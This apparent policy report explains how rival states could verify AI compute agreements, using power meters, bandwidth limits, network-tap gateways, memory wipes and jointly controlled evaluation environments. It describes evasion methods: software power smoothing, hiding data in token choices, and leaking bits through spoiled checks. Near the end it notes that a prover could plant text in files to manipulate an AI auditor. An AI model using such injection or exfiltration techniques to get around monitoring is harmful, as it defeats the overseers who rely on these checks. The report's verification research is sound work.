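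The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees grid reliability, issued an alert in May 2026. Its *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) explains that power demand at computing sites had dropped or started to oscillate within seconds, too fast for operators to respond. The alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), asks grid companies to install continuous recorders at these sites. It also asks them to find out what each site does, listing AI training and inference as separate categories. Companies that ignore these requests face no penalty.

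A verifier could therefore use existing meters. *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues, 2026) finds that the grid's standard high-speed meters, which typically report 30 to 120 times a second, work well between 0.1 and 2 Hz, where power draw during training often fluctuates. But NERC plans to register only sites of 20 megawatts or more, and the 5,000 H100s in the earlier example would need only about 7 megawatts.

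### Following a rhythm that drifts

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated a facility to test whether a verifier could detect hidden training with a power meter on the building. They adapted a model of training power from Ko and Zhu's *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) and wrote their own model of inference.

In the simulation, one main job accounts for 90% of the AI workload's peak power, and four small training runs and four fine-tuning runs share the rest. The main job is either the inference the operator declared or hidden training. The training cycle repeats 0.5 to 1.5 times a second, and power falls by about 30% while the chips synchronise.

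Training steps vary in length during a real run. Each step ends only when the slowest chip finishes, so an overheating chip or a congested cable can slow the whole run for anything from seconds to hours. In simulations, a test that looks for one fixed frequency detected 98% of runs when the frequency was steady, but only 23% when it typically drifted by 0.4 Hz.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham therefore borrowed a method from passive sonar, which listens for faint sounds under water, and from searches for gravitational waves. It follows a tone whose pitch wanders:

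1. Cut five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds.
2. In each frame, measure how strongly the power oscillates at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz.
3. Score each frequency by how far it stands out from the middle value in its frame. The score is a logarithm, so a frequency about 20 times as strong as the middle value scores 3.
4. Find the path through the frames, with one frequency per frame, that has the highest total score. Each move to a neighbouring frequency costs one point.
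5. Report training if the average score per frame exceeds a threshold.

Suppose the path is at 0.875 Hz, and in the next frame that frequency scores 0.5 while the neighbouring 0.9375 Hz scores 3. Moving gives 3 − 1 = 2 points and staying gives 0.5, so the best path will probably move. Random fluctuations rarely produce a long series of good moves. The Viterbi algorithm finds the best of about 10^49 possible paths without trying them all, because it keeps only the best route to each frequency in each frame.

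The researchers set the threshold so that 1% of windows without the hidden run would raise a false alarm. At that threshold, the tracker detected every undisguised run with a drift of up to 0.4 Hz, and 96% of those with the largest drift they tested, 1.5 Hz.

The meter must take at least two readings a second, each averaging the power over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. Averaging over a full second reduced detection just as much, because each reading then covers a whole cycle of a one-second rhythm and the highs and lows cancel out. Data centres' own power records may be too coarse. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a cluster whose racks average their power over one second and log it every few seconds.

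### From five minutes to a day

With a 1% false-alarm rate per five-minute window, a verifier would get about three false alarms a day from one honest site (288 windows × 0.01 = 2.88) and nearly 300 from 100 honest sites. A verifier that sent inspectors after every alarm would soon lose the prover's cooperation.

The verifier can instead pool the evidence. For each window, it calculates p, the share of training-free windows that score at least as high, and converts it into a factor:

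e = 1/(2√p).

The test converts each window's p-value into a factor, multiplies the factors from successive windows, and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. A window with p = 0.01 contributes a factor of 5, while an ordinary window with p = 0.5 contributes about 0.7. Four windows with a factor of 5 give a product of 625, and a fifth triggers the alarm by raising it to 3,125.

For an honest site, the factor averages 1, so the product has at most a one-in-1,000 chance of passing 1,000, however long the verifier watches. In 2,000 simulated days without hidden training, this test raised three alarms. The guarantee assumes that false alarms in different windows are independent, which may not hold at a real site with a persistent background rhythm.

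Pooling matters most when the operator tries to hide training. Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested eight types of disguise, and only one hid a large share of windows from the tracker. They ran two versions of that type for one simulated day each.

| | Most effective version | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| Five-minute windows missed | 73% | 55% |
| Runs caught within an hour | 44% | 68% |
| Runs caught within six hours | 75% | 100% |
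| Runs caught within a day | 87% | 100% |
| Extra compute to train an equally good model | 93% | 267% |

Of the 200 runs with the most effective version, 26 went undetected for the whole day. For 25 of them, the evidence did not build up over time, so the test would probably never have caught them. A six-week run therefore does not give the verifier 42 independent chances to detect it.

With 93% more compute, the earlier example would need 9.7 million chip-hours instead of five million, and 5,000 chips would take nearly 12 weeks instead of six. The 93% figure comes from a model with only 30 million parameters, and better settings reduced it to 81%. It is unknown whether a frontier model would need a similar amount of extra compute.

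### When the operator smooths the power

Operators have an innocent reason to remove the rhythm from their power draw, since grid companies want a steady load. *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (Chatterjee, 2026), a talk on the report of the same name, lists grid operators in Alberta, Texas and elsewhere that are proposing limits on such oscillations. A verifier therefore can't treat a smooth load as suspicious.

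One approach is to store energy. The *EasyRider* (2026) prototype is a power supply for a rack of servers. When the rack's draw suddenly drops by 80%, the power drawn from the grid changes gradually, over 30 seconds or more. Nvidia's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI* describes racks that combine energy storage with power caps and deliberate extra work for the chips.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham did not model an energy store large enough to flatten the load completely, but they point out that the verifier could place its meter between the store and the chips. The verifier could also measure the store itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training. If the store is inside the rack, the verifier needs a meter for every rack. At 16 H100s per rack, the 5,000-chip example would require 313 meters instead of one.

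Software smoothing is harder to get around. A program gives the chips meaningless calculations during pauses, so the chips themselves draw steadier power and moving the meter doesn't help. In *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, such a program completely removed the power pulses of training and slowed the work by less than 3%. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes a version that the company has already deployed on real training jobs.

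Software smoothing is the most serious challenge to the claim that hiding training is expensive. In the simulation, however, the tracker still found every run when the operator raised the power during pauses. Grid engineers want to remove dangerous swings, so they might ignore a weak rhythm that a sensitive detector could find. Someone needs to test the tracker on readings from a cluster that uses software smoothing.

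### What real meters have recorded

Public power measurements of whole AI data centres are scarce. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026), for example, recorded the power of H100s ten times a second but used a model to scale the results up to a whole facility.

The most useful exception comes from the American utility Dominion Energy. In *Discerning Real-World Data Center Load Behavior*, Mishra, Pudasaini and colleagues (2026) traced power swings of 10 to 15 megawatts on a transmission line to a 100-megawatt data centre whose load rose and fell at 0.4 Hz. About a year of records showed the load oscillating at several frequencies, each for at least several days. It oscillated at 0.7 Hz in the summer of 2024 and at 0.4 Hz about a year later. The most common frequency was 0.2 Hz, which drifted in December 2024 but was steady in 2025.

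These records support two parts of the simulation: a meter outside the building can pick up a strong rhythm, and the rhythm can drift. They also suggest that the tracker's frequency band is too narrow, since 0.2 Hz is below its lower limit of 0.3 Hz. The earlier example, with one optimiser step every 3.6 seconds, would have a rhythm of 0.28 Hz and could also fall outside the band. Overtones at two or three times the basic frequency might still reveal such a run. The verifier could also lower the band's limit by using longer frames.

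Mishra and colleagues did not identify the workload, so the data centre may not have been training a model at all.

### A rhythm is not proof of training

Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested their detectors on five simulated loads that were not training, including inference requests that arrived at regular intervals and a chip's power-control cycle. Even detectors that combined the tracker with other measures classified at least 97% of these traces as training. A verifier could keep a list of harmless rhythms at each site, as gravitational-wave researchers do for their instruments, but compiling it would require access to the site. If the site may run some training, the verifier must also determine whether a rhythm comes from a permitted run.

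The rhythm doesn't show how much computation took place, and total energy use is a poor measure of it, because the energy per operation depends on the number format and even on the values being processed. From measurements on A100 chips, Kimpson and colleagues calculated that a prover could hide at least 41% of a machine's capacity from a power meter. At a site with 10,000 H100s, that would be enough to complete the earlier example run in about seven weeks. If the verifier could also repeat the declared work and impose other strict conditions, the hidden share would be at most 5.9%, and the same run would take nearly a year.

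Some training may not cause regular swings in power use. In asynchronous training, chips do not wait for one another at every step, which avoids the swings but can make the model less accurate or slower to train. Training spread over many sites may also produce a weaker signal at each one. The simulation did not include reinforcement learning.

### What the meter gives away

A power meter reveals when a large run starts, pauses and ends, but not its weights, code or data. An observer could estimate the number of chips from the total power, and the time per step from how often the power rises and falls. Together, these give a rough count of the operations per step, which the running cap on compute described earlier would also reveal.

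The electricity company can already learn much of this. Dominion's records also showed when the data centre had moved its load from one supply line to another. A company that owns a data centre may therefore lose little by letting a verifier read the meter, while a state with a military data centre and its own power plant may lose more.

Instruments that take faster readings or sit closer to the chip are more likely to expose confidential details. Researchers have recovered details of a model's architecture from a chip's magnetic field. A verifier that wants to reassure the prover should use the slowest meter that still works, which takes two to four readings a second.

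Grid companies routinely use meters that are fast enough, but as of December 2026 the detector is still only a design. Kimpson, Baker and Graham plan to test it with an external meter on real training across many chips, but they do not yet have the hardware.

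## Can network monitoring rule out hidden training?

Chips that train a model together have to send each other enormous amounts of data, while chips that serve customers mostly handle text. A verifier could use this difference without looking inside the chips, either by limiting how much data the cables carry or by recording the traffic and checking later whether permitted work explains it.

### Gradients and text

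In data parallelism, the usual way of spreading training over many chips, each group of chips holds a complete copy of the model and processes its own share of the examples. After every step, the groups average their gradients, which contain one number for each weight. A group that answers customers needs only to receive prompts and send out tokens.

Scher and Thiergart compare the two for Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained largely in groups, or pods, of 128 H100s. A training step took 6.2 seconds. At two bytes per number, each pod has to send and receive

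405 billion × 2 bytes ÷ 6.2 seconds ≈ 131 gigabytes per second.

For inference, they estimate that a pod can read about 40,000 tokens of prompts per second. The model's vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to identify one:

40,000 × 17 bits ÷ 8 ≈ 85 kilobytes per second.

Training therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as inference. Scher and Thiergart extrapolated the inference figure from a test with 16 chips, so it could be well off, but even a large error would still leave a wide gap.

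### Slow links between fast groups

Scher and Thiergart propose keeping the fast links inside each pod and slowing the links between pods. A pod of 128 chips can run a large model efficiently, but frontier training needs thousands of chips to work together.

The limit has to be above 85 kilobytes per second so that inference can continue, but far below what a developer would need for training even after doing everything possible to save bandwidth. Scher and Thiergart assume such a developer could compress the gradients by a factor of 100 and exchange them 100 times less often. Each pod would then send about 8 gigabytes every 620 seconds, or 13 megabytes per second. They suggest a limit of 125 kilobytes (1 megabit) per second, which would slow this training by a factor of about 100.

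A developer could also place different layers of the model in different pods, an arrangement called pipeline parallelism. The pods would then exchange each token's intermediate results instead of gradients. If each result consisted of 5,000 two-byte numbers, the link could carry results for 12.5 tokens per second. Even with hundredfold compression, training would be about 2,000 times slower than Llama's.

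Loading a model of Llama's size through the slow link would take 75 days. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest equipment with a physical switch that allows full speed for a short time, perhaps once every 48 hours. A pod that exchanged gradients only during these windows would have to take about 28,000 training steps on its own between windows. But the verifier would also need to know what the pod loads, because a fast link can deliver a newly trained model as easily as an approved one.

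Inspectors would use cameras to help check the cables and switches and make sure no pod has a hidden radio link. They would learn how many chips the site has and how the operator has connected them, but would not need the weights, code or data. Images and video are harder to accommodate because they use much more bandwidth than text. A government that left the agreement could also quickly restore the fast links.

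Scher and Thiergart expect that engineers could have bandwidth limits ready in less than two years. According to Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, Anthropic already limits uploads from its systems to slow the theft of model weights. Using bandwidth limits to prevent training, however, is still only a proposal.

### Training with less communication

Researchers have been developing ways to train over slow connections, mostly for reasons unrelated to treaties. In one method, DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites average their changes. A 2026 version, Decoupled DiLoCo, can combine different types of chip and continue when some of them fail.

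*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) uses a simulator built from published experiments to estimate what developers could train over ordinary internet connections of 100 megabits per second. In the most recent experiment, Covenant-72B's developers compressed the data exchanged while training the language model by a factor of 146, with almost no loss of quality. The chips spent 94.5% of their time computing instead of waiting for data.

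In the simulations, infrequent exchanges wasted 2% to 10% of the compute, and compression wasted about 1%. The biggest loss usually came from averaging many copies of the model that had drifted apart, which left between 15% and 90% of the compute effective. Distributed training cost about three times as much as training in one place. Rahman concludes that a well-funded developer could exceed the compute thresholds in existing laws and proposals with sites too small to require registration. He recommends stricter registration rules, chip tracking and protection for whistleblowers.

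This is a serious problem for rules that cover only large data centres, but the connections Rahman studied are 100 times faster than Scher and Thiergart's limit. The table shows how long one pod would need to send its gradients for a model the size of Llama 3.1.

| Link | Uncompressed (810 gigabytes) | Compressed 146 times (5.5 gigabytes) |
|---|---|---|
| 400 gigabits per second, typical inside a data centre | 16 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
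| 100 megabits per second, as in Rahman's simulations | 18 hours | 7 minutes |
| 1 megabit per second, Scher and Thiergart's limit | 75 days | 12 hours |

In 12 hours, a pod could complete about 7,000 training steps at Llama's pace. The experiments Scher and Thiergart cited ran at most 500 steps between exchanges. At 500 steps, a model with 150 million parameters did about as well as with ordinary training, but one with 1.1 billion did worse.

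It is uncertain how much training would suffer at 7,000 steps. Rahman estimates that the loss grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. For a model with 250 billion parameters, the loss is about 9% at 50 steps and would be only 19% at 7,000 if this pattern held that far. The limit would then slow training much less than Scher and Thiergart intended. The verifier could tighten the limit. Scher and Thiergart think text could be compressed to less than one bit per token, so inference might need only 5 kilobytes per second instead of 85.

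Reinforcement learning is harder to restrict this way because most of the work can consist of generating rollouts, which would pass through the slow links like any other text. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes a developer that generates rollouts with the 95% of its compute under verification and uses a hidden 5% for the rest of the training. However, the monitored pods would also need regular copies of the updated model, so the verifier could still slow the process by limiting incoming data and checking which weights each pod loads.

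### Recording what crosses the boundary

Bandwidth limits restrict how much data passes, regardless of its content. A network tap copies the traffic on a cable, so a verifier can also check the content. Other industries routinely use taps. Cankaya mentions 60 devices that record and timestamp traffic at the Frankfurt stock exchange, and others that telephone companies use for legal wiretaps.

The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues designed for AI data centres would commit the prover to everything that enters or leaves. Customers' requests arrive encrypted, and a server at the edge of the site decrypts them. The gateway sits between this server and the internal network, where it can read both the requests and the answers. A large site would need many gateways, and guards would have to make sure the chips have no other connection to the outside.

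A prover could try to hide messages in the technical information that accompanies each packet of data, or in the timing of the packets. The gateway therefore overwrites any technical fields the sender can choose freely and releases packets on a fixed schedule, which delays them by 10 to 100 milliseconds.

Some of the overwritten fields must be random, because predictable values would make the connections easier to attack. If either side chose them alone, it could use them to send messages. Each side therefore commits to a random number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two. If the prover picks 0110 and the verifier picks 1010, the result is 1100, with a 1 wherever the two differ. The result is unpredictable as long as at least one side chose at random.

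The gateway then hashes the content of each group of packets and sends the hashes to the verifier over a separate optical fibre. The prover has to be sure that nothing else leaves through this fibre, so a passive splitter divides the light between two fibres and gives the prover a copy of the signal. The prover calculates the same hashes from its own records and compares them with the copy.

The verifier's hashing chip could still hide a message in the timing or the light itself, so the prover's own device receives the hashes and sends them on with new timing. A second splitter lets the verifier check that this device has not changed the hashes.

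The prover has to store all the original data in case the verifier later asks for some of it. For a site with 100,000 chips that each generate 2,000 tokens per second, Cankaya and colleagues calculate that this data would come to 1,260 petabytes a year. The disks would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre. Most of the data is formatting, because they assume that the site sends each token in its own 200-byte message. The tokens alone would take up about 14 petabytes.

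Storing the data creates a risk because they include customers' conversations. Baker and colleagues list this among the confidentiality concerns of checking inference. If each hash covers too little text, a verifier could also recover the text by hashing guesses until one matches. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that one specialised chip could guess sequences of up to about seven tokens in a month, so they recommend either putting at least ten tokens in each message or hashing many packets together.

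The gateway is also still only a design. Cankaya and colleagues ran a software simulation at 39 megabits per second, while a single cable at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 gigabits per second. Commercial devices already record or clean up traffic at such speeds, but nobody has yet combined these functions in a gateway that two rivals could trust.

### Limiting what remains unexplained

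A prover could also hide information in the small differences that a verifier tolerates when it repeats inference. Cankaya and colleagues estimate from Rinberg and colleagues' tests that this leaves room for about 0.1 hidden bits per token. A site with 200,000 chips, each generating 2,000 tokens per second, could secretly send out up to 40 megabits per second, enough to transfer a one-terabyte model in under three days.

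That is the worst case, in which every chip generates text at full speed and the prover controls every answer. It comes to about 26 kilobits per second for every 128 chips, one-fortieth of Scher and Thiergart's limit. Checking the content of the traffic can therefore be much stricter than limiting its volume. Reproducing the answers exactly would close most of the remaining gap. Cankaya and colleagues report that the Chinese company DeepSeek published software in 2026 that does this, apparently with little loss of speed.

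*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* (2026) bases a verification system on the size of this gap. All traffic from the prover's chips passes through a device that records commitments to it. The verifier picks outputs at random, and the prover has to show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts them well. More accurate predictions leave less room in the outputs for information that the permitted computation doesn't explain.

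The size of the gap can be measured in bits. If the permitted computation gives an output the probability q, the unexplained information is

−log₂ q.

A token with a probability of 50% contributes one bit, and a token with a probability of 99% contributes 0.0145 bits. Suppose 980 of an answer's 1,000 tokens have a probability of 99% and the other 20 have a probability of 50%. The total is 980 × 0.0145 + 20 × 1, or about 34 bits. Probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so at most 2^34 answers are at least this likely. The prover can convey at most 34 bits by choosing among them, compared with about 17,000 bits without a check.

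At a site with 5,000 chips each generating 2,000 tokens per second, 34 bits per 1,000 tokens comes to 340 kilobits per second. A hidden model with 100 billion parameters takes up 200 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Sending it out of the site would take 54 days at that rate, compared with less than three hours without the check.

To keep the prover's information confidential, the check could take place in a sealed enclosure controlled by either side, or the prover could use zero-knowledge proofs. Rinberg and colleagues tested the underlying idea in the laboratory, but the complete system exists only as a design, with a plan for a prototype.

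### Hidden work inside the building

Taps at the boundary can stop the results of hidden training from leaving, but not the training itself. A prover could train a forbidden model on the monitored chips and keep it there until the agreement ends. It could also use the model inside the building and send out only a short result, such as the answer to a research question, which might fit into a few thousand bits. Cankaya and colleagues consider this a greater risk than the theft of large files. Their gateway also does not limit information hidden in incoming requests.

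Even if permitted work explains every output, the prover may have overstated how much computation that work needed. Baker and colleagues point out that it could declare inference whose outputs it can predict with less computation than running the model would take, and use the spare capacity for training.

Network taps inside the data centre could observe training directly. Cankaya suggests monitoring the boundary of each pod of a few hundred chips, because any gradients exchanged between pods would have to cross it. This works for inference, but permitted training would need either a boundary around the whole cluster or taps on the cluster's fastest links. Those links carry too much data to record in full, so the taps would have to sample it at random. Engineers are still testing whether they can split the light on such fast links without disturbing the connection.

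*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* (2026) proposes testing how a data centre's computations depend on one another. An answer to a customer depends on a fixed model and one conversation, whereas each training step depends on all the steps before it. The paper defines a property, compartmentalization, that inference naturally has and frontier training necessarily lacks. A data centre would prove that its work has this property without revealing confidential information. The paper argues that no frontier training run could pass the test, even with an algorithm designed to evade it. If that is correct, the test would address hidden training more directly than a check on outputs, but the proposal is still at the design stage.

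### Filling the memory

Hidden training must also store its progress. For the earlier example of a model with 100 billion parameters, the weights and the optimiser's values take up 1.2 terabytes. If the verifier could make the prover erase everything at regular intervals, the prover would have to restart the training or store its progress elsewhere.

The verifier can use a memory challenge to test whether a machine is storing hidden data. The prover fills all of the machine's memory with data that the verifier specifies, and the verifier then asks for the contents of random locations. The prover can answer every question only if it has stored the specified data, which leaves no room for anything else. A full rack of servers holds about 500 terabytes, including its disks. To have a 95% chance of detecting 1.2 terabytes of hidden data, the verifier would need to check about 1,250 locations.

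Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* (2026) describes the first tests, by an engineering company. Sending 500 terabytes of random data to a rack over a 400-gigabit link would take two to three hours, so the engineers had the machine generate the data from a short starting value. Each block is a hash of earlier blocks:

L(n) = H(n ∘ L(p₁) ∘ … ∘ L(p_k)),

where p₁ to p_k are the blocks on which block n depends. A prover that has thrown a block away must work through many others to get it back, and the time limit for each answer does not allow this. The main processor in the tests could calculate about 41,000 hashes in a time limit of one millisecond, so the engineers used blocks that take at least 65,536 to recalculate.

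They first tried this on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer. The program filled more than 1,900 of the computer's 2,000 megabytes of working memory, along with an attached disk. They then measured how fast a server with Nvidia H200 chips ran the calculations, and estimated that wiping the working memory of one server with the newer GB200 chips would take 43 minutes. Doing this once a day would take up 3% of the server's time.

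Disks are much slower to fill. In a test, filling a one-terabyte disk took more than an hour and a half, and filling the 15 terabytes in a GB200 server could take over 24 hours. Operators might avoid this by keeping the disks outside the part of the system they have to wipe. A small part of the memory must also remain untouched because it holds the operating system and drivers. The engineers hope to keep this below one gigabyte.

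The prover must not be able to move hidden data to another machine during the test. Cankaya notes that reading from local memory takes about 100 nanoseconds, while reading from another server takes one or two microseconds. A precise timer near the chips could detect the difference, but Cankaya knows of no demonstration. The one-millisecond limit in Amodo Design's calculations is far too long to detect it, so the verifier would have to disconnect the machines from each other or wipe all of them and the network switches at once.

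Memory challenges would work best together with bandwidth limits. Before a wipe, a pod might send out a compressed record of what the model had learned, but it would then have to bring the partly trained model back in, and 200 gigabytes would take more than 18 days at one megabit per second. If its memory were wiped every day, the pod would never finish loading the model. The verifier would also have to check that the pod loads only approved weights when the fast link is open, which it could do by comparing their hash with a commitment.

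A wipe reveals almost nothing about the prover's work, because the verifier sees only data that it specified itself. The verifier does learn how much memory each machine has, and the wipe interrupts service to customers. The method is at the second stage of maturity, laboratory demonstration, but only on a hobby computer. The wipe times for AI servers are estimates.

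## Who examines the evidence, and what could still leak?

In a memory wipe, the verifier examines only data it chose, but methods that use training transcripts, recorded traffic or repeated inference require someone or something to inspect the prover's secrets. Most designs leave this to an evaluation environment, a sealed computing facility that takes in confidential evidence and releases only an agreed verdict.

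### A data centre that neither side controls alone

Harack and colleagues propose that the prover and the verifier build, guard and monitor a data centre together, preferably in a neutral country. Nothing would enter or leave unless both agreed. The prover would send in the original data behind its commitments, and the centre's computers would check the data against the committed hashes, run the tests and delete everything except the results. Each side might also keep the right to wipe or destroy every memory device in the building, in case the other side attacked.

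The verifier may also have secrets to protect, since a test for knowledge of biological weapons may itself contain such knowledge (Harack, 2026, *AI Verification*). A prover that knows the questions could also train its model to pass. Protected computing on existing chips lets both sides review the code while hiding parts of their data from each other, as in the pilot with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. Harack considers this good enough for commercial models but not for state secrets, because its designers did not build it to keep out the United States or China.

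Some evidence may need human judgement. Microsoft and Huawei already let governments examine sensitive source code in controlled rooms. Harack and colleagues suggest that human assessors could study disputed evidence and report one bit per judgement, compliant or not. But assessors would remember what they saw, so the prover might insist that they not work for any government or leading AI company for some years. In the extreme case, assessors would live and work at an isolated site for years, which Harack and colleagues think would rarely be workable.

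The prover could also agree not to use a new model until it has passed the verifier's tests. Hardware in the prover's data centre would encrypt the finished model with keys from both sides, and the verifier would release its key after the tests. A prover that had spent $100 million on training would have a strong reason to cooperate, but it would also risk having to train the model again if the agreement collapsed during the tests.

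### Three computers that have to agree

Cankaya prefers to put the evaluation environment inside the prover's own data centre, so confidential data never leaves the building, even in encrypted form. The environment would contain at least three small clusters, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. They would use different hardware, software and suppliers, so a single flaw is unlikely to affect them all. Optical splitters would give all three the same inputs, and nothing would leave the environment unless their outputs matched.

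This rule protects each side as long as its own computer works properly. The prover could obtain a false verdict of compliance only by corrupting both the verifier's computer and the third party's, and the verifier could smuggle out a secret in a verdict only by corrupting both the prover's computer and the third party's. Two computers would give the same protection, but a third can help investigators work out which one is wrong when the results differ.

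Suppose the verifier wants to check some traffic that the prover has described as an answer to a customer:

1. The verifier sends the hashes of that traffic into the environment through a one-way optical link. The sending end has a laser but no receiver, and the receiving end has no laser.
2. The prover supplies the original traffic, its description of the contents and everything the computers need to repeat the work, such as the weights, the software versions and the batch size.
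3. Each computer hashes the traffic and compares the result with the verifier's hashes. It then reassembles the question and the answer from the packets.
4. Each computer repeats the declared inference and compares the result with the recorded answer.
5. Each computer applies the agreed rules, for example by checking that the model is on a list of approved models.
6. The computers compare their verdicts. If they agree, a device controlled by the prover sends the verdict out with new timing, as it would with the hashes from a network tap. Both sides receive a copy.

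If every check passes, the verdict may contain only the hashes that the verifier asked about. If the prover can't produce the data, or the data doesn't match the hashes, it fails the challenge. A mismatch in the repeated inference is harder to interpret, as discussed earlier. If the computers produce different results, no verdict is released and an investigation begins.

Repeating the inference is the most demanding step. A computer simple enough to trust is too slow to run a large model, so Cankaya proposes that it pass the calculation to ordinary AI chips. The trusted computer would withhold the recorded answer from those chips, because a corrupted chip could copy it instead of running the model. The three clusters also have to reproduce the same rounding on different hardware. Cankaya has written software that imitates the original chip's order of additions and demonstrated it on a model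 with four billion parameters, but has not yet optimised it for speed.

Deciding whether a customer used a model for something forbidden is less clear-cut than checking a calculation. A language model could read the evidence and give a verdict. Cankaya points to *Agentic Witnessing*, a protocol in which an AI auditor reads private files but can answer only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", so each answer reveals at most two bits. However, the prover supplies the files and could plant text in them that manipulates the auditor.

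Cankaya's environment is still only a design. Aircraft and railway systems routinely compare the outputs of redundant computers, but mainly to catch accidental faults, not sabotage. The number of environments a treaty would need is also undecided. Putting one in every data centre would keep the evidence on site but create many rooms to guard. A few shared ones would be easier to guard, but the prover would have to send its secrets off site.

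### What nuclear inspectors tried

Arms-control researchers have worked on a similar problem since the early 1990s. Before a state dismantles a nuclear warhead, inspectors may want to confirm that it is genuine. Measuring its radiation could confirm this but would also reveal details of the design. An information barrier is a system that analyses the measurements internally and displays only "pass" or "fail".

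Several countries built prototypes. Cankaya describes CIVET, which ran jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides could inspect, and TRIS, which used custom electronics that only analysed a compressed radiation spectrum. *Trusted Processor* (Kryukov, Talantov and colleagues, 2007) reported that a Russian weapons laboratory had evaluated a processor from Sandia, an American laboratory, and was developing its own. Britain and Norway designed a barrier together and, according to the UK government (2010), tested two prototypes in June 2009 at a mock dismantlement site in Norway, with Norway playing the nuclear-armed state and Britain the inspector.

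No information barrier gained wide acceptance in almost thirty years of research, according to Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*. The host has to be sure that the barrier doesn't leak secrets, and the inspector has to be sure that no hidden switch makes it display a false "pass". Tests can show that the barrier gives correct answers under test conditions, but not that it will still do so after someone operates a hidden switch. The inspector also can't check a suspicious result against the measurements, because the barrier is designed to withhold them.

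Taking the device apart cannot rule out tampering. Philippe and d'Errico (2020), in *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections*, point out that a saboteur can alter hardware below the level of individual transistors. Kütt and Glaser therefore built a prototype around the 6502, a 1970s processor with about 3,500 transistors. Its designers could not have foreseen its use in warhead inspections, so they are unlikely to have built in a way to cheat in them.

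In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) used no electronics. They sent neutrons through two objects and used special detectors to confirm that the objects were identical, without revealing their shape or composition.

Neither solution works for AI, because a 6502 processor can't repeat a language model's computations and a neutron beam can't compare two sets of weights. Zero-knowledge proofs are the closest digital equivalent of the neutron test, but they are still too slow to replace an evaluation environment.

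This history is one reason Cankaya wants rivals to share only simple optical parts. For example, either side can examine a splitter made by fusing glass fibres under a microscope. Sharing such parts is more realistic than sharing processors, but it leaves a difficult security problem. The verifier's computer would handle the prover's secrets inside the prover's building, and both sides would have to make sure it had no other way to communicate.

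### How yes-or-no answers add up

Even a perfect information barrier reveals something through its answers. Suppose a training run used 9 × 10^24 operations, as in the earlier example. The verifier knows that the total was at most 10^25, and may choose any threshold and ask whether the total was above it.

| Question | Answer | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|
| Above 5 × 10^24? | Yes | 5 to 10 × 10^24 |
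| Above 7.5 × 10^24? | Yes | 7.5 to 10 × 10^24 |
| Above 8.75 × 10^24? | Yes | 8.75 to 10 × 10^24 |
| Above 9.375 × 10^24? | No | 8.75 to 9.375 × 10^24 |

Each answer halves the range, so after ten answers it is 1/2^10, or about a thousandth, of its original size. The verifier then knows that the run used between 8.994 and 9.004 × 10^24 operations.

The simplest defence is to fix the question in the agreement, for example "Did the run use more than 10^25 operations?" Asking this again about a finished run gives the same answer and no new information. An expected answer also reveals very little. If 99% of runs comply, the average information in one answer is

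−0.99 × log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 × log₂ 0.01 ≈ 0.08 bits.

The agreement should also specify when the verifier may ask questions. If the verifier can ask every day whether an unfinished run has passed a threshold, the day the answer changes shows how fast the run is progressing.

Investigations may need questions that nobody planned, so the agreement should limit how many the verifier can ask. By asking whether a run's total compute exceeds a threshold, and choosing a new threshold after each answer, the verifier could narrow the total to an eighth of the original range in three questions. The limit has to cover every question about the same run, because otherwise the verifier could ask about the run's cost or duration and work out the compute from that.

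The verifier can also learn more than intended through the data it supplies. Harack and colleagues consider a sealed comparison, meant to reveal undeclared data centres, between a state's declared power grid and the verifier's own estimates. The verifier could choose its estimates to expose sensitive details, for instance by changing one site on its list and seeing whether the list still matched. The prover might also find out what the verifier's intelligence services know.

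Failed checks can also leak information. Cankaya notes that the verifier's computer could leak one bit by deliberately producing a wrong result, which would block the verdict. He therefore wants the two sides to agree on how many faults to tolerate before investigating.

Even a strict limit on faults lets some information leak, because the verifier's computer could also choose which checks to spoil. With 3,200 checks and up to three tolerated faults, about 5.5 billion patterns are possible, enough to convey 32 bits. That is far too little to steal a model, but a quarter of a 128-bit encryption key. Cankaya warns that inside an evaluation environment, even a few leaked bits could matter.

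### What physical signals have revealed

Researchers have shown that sensors near the chips can pick up information about a model's architecture, its weights and its users' text, none of which a verdict would contain.

*Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (Maia, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) found that a GPU's magnetic field can expose the architecture of the network it runs. In 2026, Xiao, Feng and colleagues reported recovering complete architectures from several metres away, even through walls. A verifier's instrument close to the chip could therefore collect trade secrets, even if it is only meant to tell training from inference.

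*Kraken* (2026) found that a GPU's electromagnetic emissions can also leak information about individual weights. The emissions were still measurable one metre away, through glass. This falls far short of copying a frontier model, which has hundreds of billions of weights, but it undermines the assumption that physical measurements can't reveal weights.

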